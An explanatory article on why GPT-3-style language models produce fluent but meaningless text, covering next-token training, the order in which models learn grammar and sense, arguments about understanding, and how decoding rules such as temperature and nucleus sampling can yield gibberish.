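# Fluent but meaningless text from GPT-3-style language models, and whether such models understand words

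## What GPT-3 is, and what counts as fluent but meaningless text

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The American company OpenAI described it in May 2020. Given a few opening words, it continued them in grammatical English and a matching style, but some of what it wrote made no sense. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* that it "has no idea what it's talking about", and critics soon called such systems "stochastic parrots". Others thought that no program could predict so much text so well without learning something about what the words mean.

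A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word ("Turing" might come out as "Tu" and then "ring"), and GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, calls a model autoregressive when it predicts the next token from the tokens before it and repeats the step until it has a whole passage. Given the words "The kettle began to", such a model might assign "boil" a probability of 0.5, "whistle" 0.3 and "sing" 0.05, and spread the remainder thinly over everything else. A separate rule, the decoding rule, then picks one token. The program adds that token to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the longer text. The probability of a passage of n tokens is therefore a product:

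P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. The formula has no term for truth, topic or sense, so these can affect the output only by making some tokens more likely than others. A model could not work by looking up passages from its training data, because there are more possible strings of eighteen tokens than atoms in the observable universe.

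Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of this kind and reserved the name GPT-3 for the largest. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it learned from 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from other web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. The model can take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words, so it loses access to the beginning of a longer piece. It learned from text alone, which Brown and colleagues listed as a limitation because the model lacked grounding, the link between a word and the things, perceptions or uses in the world that it is about.

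In 2020 GPT-3 was a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. To get a translation, a user would typically write a few English sentences with their French versions, add one more English sentence, and let the model continue the text. A plain request could fail. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a random web page containing that request would continue.

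OpenAI addressed this problem with a second round of training, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, 40 hired contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained on these. The contractors then ranked several machine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a second model was trained on the rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the team used 31,000 prompts to adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that its answers received high scores from the second model. Raters preferred the resulting system, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Asked about the Moon landing, InstructGPT replied that people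 went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

The assistants of 2026 developed from this procedure but differ from GPT-3 at nearly every stage. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over thirty times GPT-3's total, and more than a billion images, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its training data also included audio, video and text written by other models. Such models have since been trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long internal text before they answer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also describes "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after the prediction stage. A later model in that line can run engineering work for days and coordinate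 hundreds of subordinate agents, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Observations about GPT-3's prose therefore can't be applied to these systems without new evidence.

### Grammar, meaning and use

Linguists distinguish between syntax, semantics and pragmatics. Syntax is how words combine into well-formed sentences. Semantics is what the words and sentences mean. Pragmatics is what people do with a sentence in a particular situation, including everything a listener gathers beyond the literal wording. For example, "Can you reach the salt?" is usually a request to pass it. GPT-3 failed at pragmatics when it brought up relativity. A sentence about relativity can be grammatical, meaningful and true, and still be no use to a six-year-old who wanted to hear about astronauts.

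The standard case of syntax without semantics comes from *Syntactic Structures* (1957), in which the linguist Noam Chomsky set two strings side by side:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" makes sense in any ordinary way. Nothing is both colorless and green, ideas have no color and do not sleep, and it is hard to sleep furiously. Yet English speakers accept the first string as a sentence and reject the second. Chomsky used the pair against statistical accounts of grammar. He argued that, since presumably nobody had ever uttered either string, any statistical model would have to rule out both on the same grounds.

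That last step turned out to be wrong. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text and found that it gave the scrambled string a probability about 200,000 times lower than the grammatical one. A model can evidently generalize from the word patterns it has seen to sentences it has not. But this result concerns only form, since both strings are nonsense and the higher probability of the grammatical one is no sign that the model had detected this.

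Readers can answer some questions about a text correctly from its syntax alone. In 1903, for example, Andrew Ingraham coined the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes". Nobody knows its content words, but a reader can still say what the gostak does (it distims) and what it does this to (the doshes). This is one reason why a correct answer from a machine is harder to interpret than it looks.

Whether a text is nonsense also depends partly on the reader. In 1985 a competition at Stanford University invited entrants to give Chomsky's sentence a meaning in at most 100 words of prose or 14 lines of verse. One entry interpreted the colorless green ideas as flower bulbs, dormant under the winter soil and preparing for spring. A willing reader can find meaning in much machine-generated prose the same way, which makes it unclear whether the meaning came from the model or the reader.

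### Sorting the failures

Strictly, word salad is a string of words with no recoverable meaning, whether or not it is grammatical. People have used the term for almost every fault in machine text, but much of what annoyed GPT-3's readers does not fit that definition. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) classify faults more finely. They paid crowd workers to mark faulty passages in 1,300 paragraphs of news prose, some written by people and some by machines, and collected over 41,000 marks in ten categories. The table gives an invented example of each of five kinds of failure, along with the closest of those categories.

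| Failure | Invented example | Nearest heading in Dou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical string | "Under the of seldom kitchen were because a brightly." | Grammar and Usage |
| Grammatical nonsense | "The patient Tuesday folded its arithmetic into a louder spoon." | Incoherent |
| Sentences that do not hang together | "Marta is an only child. Her brother keeps bees in Leeds. Leeds is easy to reach by train." | Self-Contradiction, Off-Prompt |
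| Coherent text against common sense | "The soup had to stay hot for the journey, so she poured it into an envelope and licked the flap." | Commonsense |
| Meaningful but false statement | "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand." | Encyclopedic |

Bad grammar and lack of meaning are separate faults. "Me want go home" breaks several rules of English, but it is clear what the speaker wants. The kitchen example in the table has both faults, whereas GPT-3's failures were interesting because they were fluent. The sentence about the patient Tuesday is grammatical but meaningless, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously."

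Each of the three sentences about Marta is unobjectionable on its own. The second and third also pick up something from the sentence before, first the family and then the city, which gives the passage some local coherence. It lacks global coherence because the whole does not keep to one topic, one set of facts and one line of events. Brown and colleagues reported similar problems in their own model, GPT-3. Its longer samples sometimes lost the thread or contradicted themselves, and occasionally a sentence or paragraph had nothing to do with its neighbors.

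A sentence can contradict another only if it asserts something. In the annotations, Dou and colleagues found that text from GPT-2 Small, an earlier OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, was so often incoherent that it could seldom contradict itself. Contradictions were more common in text from larger models and rarer again in human writing. Self-contradiction can therefore increase as a model's prose improves.

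The sentences in the soup example fit together, and a reader can picture what they describe, but paper envelopes do not hold soup. Brown and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in GPT-3, which had difficulty with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. There is no sharp line between this kind of text and grammatical nonsense. Dou and colleagues illustrate their "Incoherent" category with a woman who gives her children cheese toast but draws a map of it on her own toast, which is confusing but physically possible. They define the category as confusing text that fits none of their other language errors, so it includes different kinds of text.

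The statement about Canberra, by contrast, is false, which it could not be if it had no meaning. A reader knows what would make it true, can look the matter up, and can correct it by changing one word. Writers on AI call such an invention a hallucination when a model presents it as fact. The sentence about the patient Tuesday can't be corrected this way, because denying that Tuesday folded its arithmetic is as puzzling as asserting it.

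Philosophers have disputed whether the line between nonsense and falsehood is this firm. In 1940, Bertrand Russell offered "Quadruplicity drinks procrastination" as a meaningless sentence. W. V. Quine objected that quadruplicity does not drink anything, so the sentence is false, which would make grammatical nonsense a kind of falsehood. A practical difference remains, because a fact-checker can look up a claim about Canberra but not one about what quadruplicity drinks. The distinction also matters for measurement. Ouyang and colleagues report that instruction training cut hallucination from 41% to 21%, counting answers that added information absent from the supplied text in tasks such as summarizing. Such information might even be true, and the figures do not estimate how often GPT-3 wrote nonsense.

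Difficult text is also different from meaningless text. Of the ten headings, one covers passages that lay readers could not follow without expert knowledge, and another covers passages they could not verify without a search. The crowd workers applied both most often to the human-written articles.

### Why the text fails, and whether the model understands

Most arguments about these failures mix two questions. The first is what in the training or the choice of tokens produced a particular bad sentence. The second is whether the model understands anything at all, and the answer depends partly on what one means by understanding.

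A bad sentence does not settle the question of understanding, because it can have causes that lie outside what the model has learned. Dou and colleagues ran the same GPT-3 under several decoding rules. When the program always took the single most probable token, the output contained more marked errors than that of GPT-2 XL, a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters. When they kept that rule and added a penalty for tokens already used, the output had as few marked errors as the human articles. Whatever GPT-3 had learned about words was identical in both runs. (The passages were single paragraphs, so the comparison is silent on coherence over several pages.)

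GPT-3's performance also depends on the form of the request. In one test, Brown and colleagues asked for the last word of a passage, which a reader can guess only from the wider context. GPT-3 got 76% right unaided and 86% after several worked examples in fill-in-the-blank form, with no change to its parameters. Without the examples, nothing indicates to a model that the passage must end after one word, so it gives some probability to longer continuations that are equally good English. OpenAI made a broader claim of the same type in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Because instruction training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, the company argued that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. That inference from proportions is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what those abilities amount to. On another test, judging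 whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 stayed close to chance however many worked examples it was given.

Good text doesn't settle whether a model understands words either. Brown and colleagues found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's short news articles from human ones, but a program might write convincing articles just by learning how they usually go. Similarly, a traveler can say a phrasebook sentence in a flawless accent without knowing which word means "station".

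Knowing whether GPT-3 understands words would not explain why it sometimes writes nonsense. People who understand a subject well can still talk nonsense about it when half asleep. And if GPT-3 understood nothing, that would also be true when it wrote sensible paragraphs, so it could not explain why one paragraph made sense and the next did not.

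## Why next-word training teaches grammar before sense

Next-word prediction produced fluent nonsense long before anyone used a neural network for it. The mathematician Claude Shannon did it by hand in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He wanted to know how much information a telegraph or telephone line can carry. He called the meaning of a message "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since the line has to deliver the right symbols whatever they mean. But how predictable the symbols are does matter, and to illustrate this for English, Shannon composed six imitations of it from the statistics of real text.

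| What each choice takes into account | Opening of Shannon's sample |
|---|---|
| Nothing (26 letters and the space, all equally likely) | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| How common each letter is | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| The letter before | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| The two letters before | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
| How common each word is | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
| The word before | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

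He made some of these using only a book. For the third sample, he opened it at random and wrote down a letter. Then he turned to another page, read until he found the same letter, and wrote down the one after it. He repeated the process with each new letter.

Each sample resembles English more than the one before. Shannon noticed that the samples tend to hold together over about twice the span the method takes into account. He described ten words from the last one, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", as not at all unreasonable. But the sample contains no story about an attack on a writer, and a few words later it moves on to "another method for the letters". Taking three or four preceding words into account would make the text smoother, but each choice would still depend only on which words have followed which in print. With a long enough span, the method would copy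 whole sentences from its source, and these would make sense only because somebody had already written them.

There is also too little text for counting to work well. GPT-3's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion three-token sequences, and its training text could contain fewer than one in 400 of them, even if no sequence occurred twice. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but many are reasonable, and the problem gets worse with each added token. Shannon's later paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), estimated the redundancy of English, which is the share of a text fixed by the structure of the language rather than freely chosen by the writer, at roughly 75%. He added that the figure might be higher if structure across paragraphs and chapters were included. Some of what helps predict the next word is therefore much further back than any table of counts can cover.

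GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that can use some of this distant evidence. After "The keys to the old filing cabinet in the hall", the next word is more likely to be "are" than "is" because of "keys", nine words back. A table of counts would need entries for ten-word strings to capture this, and this particular string probably never appeared in the text used to build the table. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. At every position, it computes a weighted mixture of the information at earlier positions. The weights depend on the tokens at those positions as well as their distance, so "keys" can get a large weight and "hall" a small one. Words that occur in similar surroundings also get similar lists of numbers, so sentences about pliers can improve predictions about scissors, whereas a table of counts treats the two words as unrelated.

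### What one training step does

None of this is in the network at the start, when its parameters are random and it gives every token roughly the same probability. Training changes the parameters in small steps. In each step the program feeds in stretches of real text, and the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary at every position. The program then looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. From these it computes the cross-entropy loss, the average number of bits by which the actual tokens surprised the model:

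L = −(1/N) × [log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)]

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each one. After "The kettle began to", the loss at the next token is 1 bit if the text continues with "boil" (probability 0.5), 1.7 bits if it continues with "whistle" (0.3), and 4.3 bits if it continues with "sing" (0.05). If the model gave the right token a probability of 1, the loss at that token would be zero. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, so it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

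Finally, the program works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it. It then takes the next batch of text. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the loss contains a reward for the actual token and no separate penalty for the others. Their probabilities fall only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. If the text says "whistle", then "boil" and "Tuesday" both count as wrong, although only "boil" would have made a good sentence. The model can learn that difference only from many texts, including some that describe kettles boiling.

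*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) considers a model that could represent any function. Such a model would reach the lowest possible loss on its training text by reproducing the exact proportions in which tokens followed each string. These proportions are useful statistics for a string that occurs thousands of times, but for one that occurs only once, reproducing them is pure memorization and doesn't help with new text. Real models have too few parameters to store everything, so they can lower the loss further only by finding regularities that cover many cases.

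### What grammar and sense are worth in bits

Some regularities lower the average loss much more than others. Suppose that the sense of a passage decides the next word at one token in 200. The passage might be about a man who died in the second sentence, and the word might be "dead" or "alive". A model that has kept track of the story gives the right word a probability of 0.9, and one that has not gives it 0.5. The better model gains

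log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 bits

at that token. Averaged over all 200 tokens, this comes to 0.004 bits. Now suppose that a rule of grammar makes the same difference, from 0.5 to 0.9, at every fifth token. The average gain is then 0.17 bits, forty times as much. Each training step follows the average, so early in training the parameters move mostly in directions that improve grammar.

A reader would give the two kinds of error different weights from those in the training score. If a program picks words in proportion to their probabilities, the weaker model will get the decisive word wrong in half of all 200-token passages, and the better one in a tenth. Describing a dead man as alive again ruins a paragraph, but learning to avoid this error hardly changes the training score.

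Once the model gives the right word a probability of 0.99 wherever grammar decides, those tokens together contribute 0.003 bits to the average loss per token. The decisive word, still at 0.5, contributes 0.005. From then on, the model can reduce its loss more by learning sense than by improving its grammar. The example therefore predicts that the model learns sense late, not that it never does. It also understates grammar's advantage, because a rule of agreement applies to nearly every noun and verb, while a fact about kettles helps only in text about kettles.

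Michaud, Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a general theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They supposed that a network acquires its knowledge and skills in separate chunks, starting with the most frequently used. If the chunks' frequency of use follows a power law, with a few useful very often and many only rarely, then the loss also falls along a smooth power law, as researchers observe when they enlarge models and datasets. Michaud's team confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets they built to test it. On this account, the training curve can look gradual even when the network acquires individual abilities abruptly.

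The distance between related words matters as well as frequency. Grammar works mostly within a sentence, whereas sense can depend on something stated a page earlier, such as who has died. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from two measurable properties of text. The uncertainty that further context could still remove shrinks with the number n of preceding tokens, roughly as n to the power −γ. The correlation between tokens n places apart also weakens, as n to the power −β. Weaker correlations take more data to detect, so the amount needed to use n tokens of context grows as n to the power 2β, and the most distant connections become learnable last. The reducible part of the loss should therefore fall with the amount of training data P as P to the power −γ/(2β), an exponent that depends only on the language.

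### The order in which models learn

Researchers can check these predictions because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each checkpoint assigned to words in natural sentences absent from the training data. They then tried to explain these probabilities with three crude predictors: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how closely related it is to the other words in its context.

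The models' predictions went through stages much like Shannon's approximations to English. They first matched the frequency of single words, then of pairs, then of triples, and so on up to strings of five, the longest in the study. This happened in transformers and in two other types of network. At the peak of the first phase, the three predictors together accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities. That share later fell, most in the largest models, but never below half.

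The relatedness of words began to matter after only 10 to 100 training steps and continued to matter throughout training. This partly explains why machine nonsense tends to stay on topic. A model that has learned word sequences and which words tend to appear together can write about a hospital and mention nurses, wards and patients in the right grammatical slots. Keeping track of which patient has gone home requires much more. The half of the variation that the crude predictors miss in large models may include that kind of tracking, since these models begin to do well on standard tests in the same phase of training in which the predictors become less accurate.

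In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) tested how much text models need to learn syntactic and semantic information. They compared models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one kind of information from a model's internal activations. For syntactic information, such as a word's part of speech, about 10 million words of training text brought 90% of the possible improvement. Semantic information, such as who did what to whom, took slightly more text, and results were still improving a little after 100 million words.

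Zhang and colleagues' models needed much more text to learn common sense than to learn grammar. In a test of grammar, the models had to prefer the acceptable sentence of a pair. After training on 100 million words, they were within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and training on 30 billion words raised their accuracy by only 6 more points. Another task required common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The bottle did not fit in the bag because it was too big." Performance on it rose substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models further training on five tests of language understanding, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. On most of these, performance improved fastest after 1 billion words and showed little sign of leveling off at 30 billion.

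Models learn the basic semantic roles within a sentence almost as early as syntax, but they acquire world knowledge and the ability to use it later. By these figures, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens were far more than it needed to learn grammar, which fits the impression that its remaining errors were mostly errors of sense. The comparison is limited because Zhang and colleagues studied RoBERTa-type models, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas GPT-3 uses only the preceding words. They also compared separate finished models, which is not quite the same as tracking one model as it learns.

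In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained small autoregressive models only on a large collection of short stories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in words that a child of three or four would understand. Each model wrote ten continuations for each of about 50 story openings, and GPT-4 marked the results out of 10. During training, the mark for grammar leveled off before the marks for creativity and for consistency with the opening. The table gives final marks for some of the models. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

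| Model | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 2 layers | 4.33 | 2.41 |
| Width 64, 8 layers | 6.14 | 4.45 |
| Width 128, 8 layers | 7.23 | 7.10 |
| Width 256, 8 layers | 7.72 | 8.02 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.62 | 9.34 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained on web text | 6.43 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 |

Doubling the model's width from 64 to 128 added 1.1 points for grammar and 2.7 for consistency, so the smallest models were worse at staying consistent with the story than at forming sentences. The early plateau in grammar is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 gave its own stories only 8.75 for grammar, which left a model at 8.4 almost no room to improve.

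Eldan and Li gave several models the words "Alice was so tired when she got back home so she went". A model with 2.5 million parameters, trained on a collection of nursery stories, continued "to bed". GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, continued "outside". Asked to continue a story in which Jane makes a face at Tom's soup, GPT-2 XL had Tom reply that soup "has to be fresh like your daughter". Tired children often go to bed in nursery stories, and the smaller model had few other facts to learn. GPT-2 XL was trained on web text, where bedtime is one subject among millions. How late a model learns a particular fact therefore seems to depend a good deal on how often that fact helps it predict the training text.

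*Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* supports the same conclusion with evidence from real speech. This 2026 study trained models on different kinds of text and tracked how well they learned verb meanings and syntax. Models trained on speech addressed to children had the highest ratio of semantic to syntactic knowledge throughout training. Models trained on conversation between adults started out similarly but then learned syntax faster. In models trained on written text, the two kinds of knowledge grew more closely together. The result depends on how syntax is measured, but it counts against the idea that models must always finish learning grammar before they start learning meaning.

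*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) provides a sharper test of form against meaning, using the rare phrase "let alone" and three similar expressions. The form of "let alone" requires a negative, so "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is bad English. Its meaning implies that the second item is the more extreme, so after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", a model that has learned the meaning should favor the statement that lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one.

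A model might favor that statement just because it is true, so Scivetti and colleagues replaced "let alone" with "or" and measured how much difference the phrase made. They also swapped the rocks to get "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one," which implies the absurd conclusion that the tiny rock is harder to lift. A model that has learned the phrase should shift toward that conclusion.

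In one study of 36 models, even the smallest did well on form. On meaning, nearly all the models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at chance or below, while a few not much larger got over 90% right. Models trained on roughly as much text as a child hears all failed. Across 19 training checkpoints of Pythia-12b, an open model with 12 billion parameters, accuracy on form peaked early, but accuracy on meaning rose above chance only well after the model's general grammar had leveled off. By the end of training, the model also shifted in the right direction for the swapped rocks, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about rocks.

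"Let alone" occurs fewer than three times per million tokens in Pythia's training text, and its meaning helps predict the next word in only some of those cases. This fits the frequency account. Scivetti and colleagues also found, consistent with that account, that gains in knowledge of meaning tended to coincide with gains in knowledge of physical relations (a correlation of 0.48) and hardly at all with gains in knowledge of form. However, the tests of form and meaning differ in more than what they test, and Scivetti and colleagues allow that better tests might detect knowledge of the meaning earlier in training and in smaller models.

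*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found similar evidence inside a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. It measured how much of the model's internal activity could be explained by a sentence's syntax and how much by its meaning. The part explained by syntax peaked much earlier in training, while the part explained by meaning built up gradually in the middle layers.

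### The argument from the last bits

If grammar is the quickest way to lower the loss, later progress must come from something else. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen used this to argue that prediction eventually requires understanding. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 response to GPT-3, he followed an imaginary model through its training, measuring the loss in bits per character.

A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, though the output is still gibberish. Learning which words go together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and from there each further gain is small and slow. Branwen illustrates this with a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" (or "he") likes sweet things. A model that guesses the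 pronoun at random needs 1 more bit than one that always gets it right. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is under 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. Calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later raises the average even less.

Gwern Branwen cited an estimate that people can predict English at about 0.7 bits per character, and he put the best models more than 0.4 bits behind. By that stage, models have already learned the easy regularities. He argued that the remaining errors must be about causes, intentions and physical facts, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt. "Nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction," he wrote.

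A small formal example supports the first half of this. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) considers artificial texts of two kinds. A proportion ρ of them are truthful, and the others give random answers. A model that can tell which kind it is reading, say from an earlier statement in the same text, will predict the true answer with confidence in the truthful ones. With many possible answers, this lowers the loss at the answer by nearly

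−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is one bit if half the texts are truthful, and 0.47 bits if nine in ten are. Keeping track of truth can therefore improve prediction. The same model will predict random answers in the untruthful texts, because random answers come next in those texts.

Branwen himself had doubts about the argument. It describes what a model with ideal predictions would have to be like, but not whether training would ever produce one. The subtle cases might need more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts and turns of phrase without learning to reason. He changed his mind after GPT-3, because new abilities kept appearing as the loss went down.

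But a falling average loss does not show which regularities a model has learned. In the worked example, following the story lowered the loss by 0.004 bits per token. A model could get the same reduction without learning anything about the story, by raising its probability for the right word from 0.90 to 0.913 at every fifth token, where grammar determines the word. The average loss can even fall while predictions of rare words get worse. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that giving a model with 85 million parameters a larger vocabulary lowered its loss on the 2,500 most common words and raised it on the 20,000 rarest. The overall loss fell because common words dominate the average.

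Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a more extreme result about copying strings of zeros and ones. If a transformer of a common type can copy some string with complete certainty, however long the string gets, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero. This happens because two nearly identical long inputs, such as a row of zeros and the same row ending in a one, become almost indistinguishable inside the network. It treats the second like the first and gets the last digit wrong, but one bad prediction among thousands barely affects the average. The training signal that would correct the error also fades. Experiments with a small transformer and with Google's Gemma 3 4B followed the predicted pattern, though less cleanly for Gemma. A single "not" in a long document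 poses a similar problem, although copying digits is very different from following a story.

The human benchmark in Branwen's argument is also doubtful. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read web text and guess each next token. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. People's unfamiliarity with tokens may explain some of the gap, since it narrowed considerably for tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may lead partly because they store more general knowledge than any person does.

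Still, people write far more coherently than GPT-2, even though it predicts text better than they do. Shlegeris and colleagues argue that this is because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh every plausible next token, including choices of spelling and layout that don't affect meaning. If they are right, the last 0.4 bits of loss can't be what separates GPT-3 from a human level of understanding, because GPT-3 was already better than people at prediction.

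Perfect prediction might still require modeling what a text is about, but this makes the loss a poor measure of how far a particular model has got. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a billion-parameter model that differed in a single training setting. One version finished with a loss 3.7% higher than another's, yet after further training on reasoning problems it solved noticeably more of them.

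## How picking one word at a time produces gibberish

The same model can produce sensible text or gibberish, depending on the decoding rule that turns its probabilities into text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues drew wide attention to this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration* (2019). They gave GPT-2 Large, a predecessor of GPT-3 with about 760 million parameters, the opening of an invented news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

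With the same parameters, the model produced different text under two decoding rules. One rule searched for the most probable continuation, and the output began with a plausible sentence about a study by researchers at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over. The other rule drew each token at random, in proportion to its probability. In that output, the unicorns became cattle "called Bolivian Cavalleros", and a professor reported, "They say, 'Lunch, marge.'"

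### From scores to a chosen token

At each step, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative, so the program converts the scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / [exp(u₁ / t) + exp(u₂ / t) + … + exp(u_V / t)]

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and t is the temperature. The exponential function makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be:

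| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most probable token, and raising it spreads probability more evenly across the tokens. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, so engineers use "temperature 0" to mean greedy decoding, which always picks the top token.

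Greedy decoding considers only one token at a time, while beam search looks for a probable passage. It keeps several partial texts at once, say 32, tries possible next tokens for each, and retains the 32 most probable results. Beam search produced the text that repeated the university's name. Pure sampling, which draws each token from the full list of probabilities at a temperature of 1, produced the text about cattle.

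Two other rules sample from a shortened list. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set N of tokens that satisfies

Σ pᵢ ≥ p, summing over the tokens i in N

where p is a threshold such as 0.95. To find this set, the program starts with the most probable token and works down the list until the total reaches p. Both rules then give every other token a probability of zero and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

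In the three-token example at temperature 1, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, which have a combined probability of 0.91. After rescaling, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 2, the first two add up to only 0.81, so the third token stays in. A high temperature can therefore keep tokens in the pool that nucleus sampling would otherwise remove.

Nucleus sampling improves on top-k by varying the number of tokens it keeps. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", only a few tokens make sense, and top-k with k set to 40 keeps dozens of bad ones. After "My aunt collects", hundreds of nouns would make sense, and the same setting excludes most of them. Holtzman and colleagues found that the nucleus usually contains between one and a thousand tokens.

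### How a small risk spoils a passage

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and at most steps nearly all of them are unsuitable. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens had a probability of 0.0000004 each, any one of them would almost never appear, but the chance of picking one of them would be 2% at each step. Holtzman and colleagues call these improbable tokens the "unreliable tail" and blame them for the incoherence of pure sampling.

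A risk of 2% sounds small, but the program takes it again at every token. The probability that a text of 100 tokens avoids all unsuitable ones is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so 87% of such texts contain at least one. Training does little to discourage this. A model that moves 2% of its probability from good tokens to bad ones raises its cross-entropy loss by only −log₂ 0.98, or 0.03 bits per token.

Each bad token also becomes part of the context for the next token. After the cattle said "Lunch, marge", the professor went on, "They don't tell what the lunch is". The second sentence follows from the first, but the first makes no sense.

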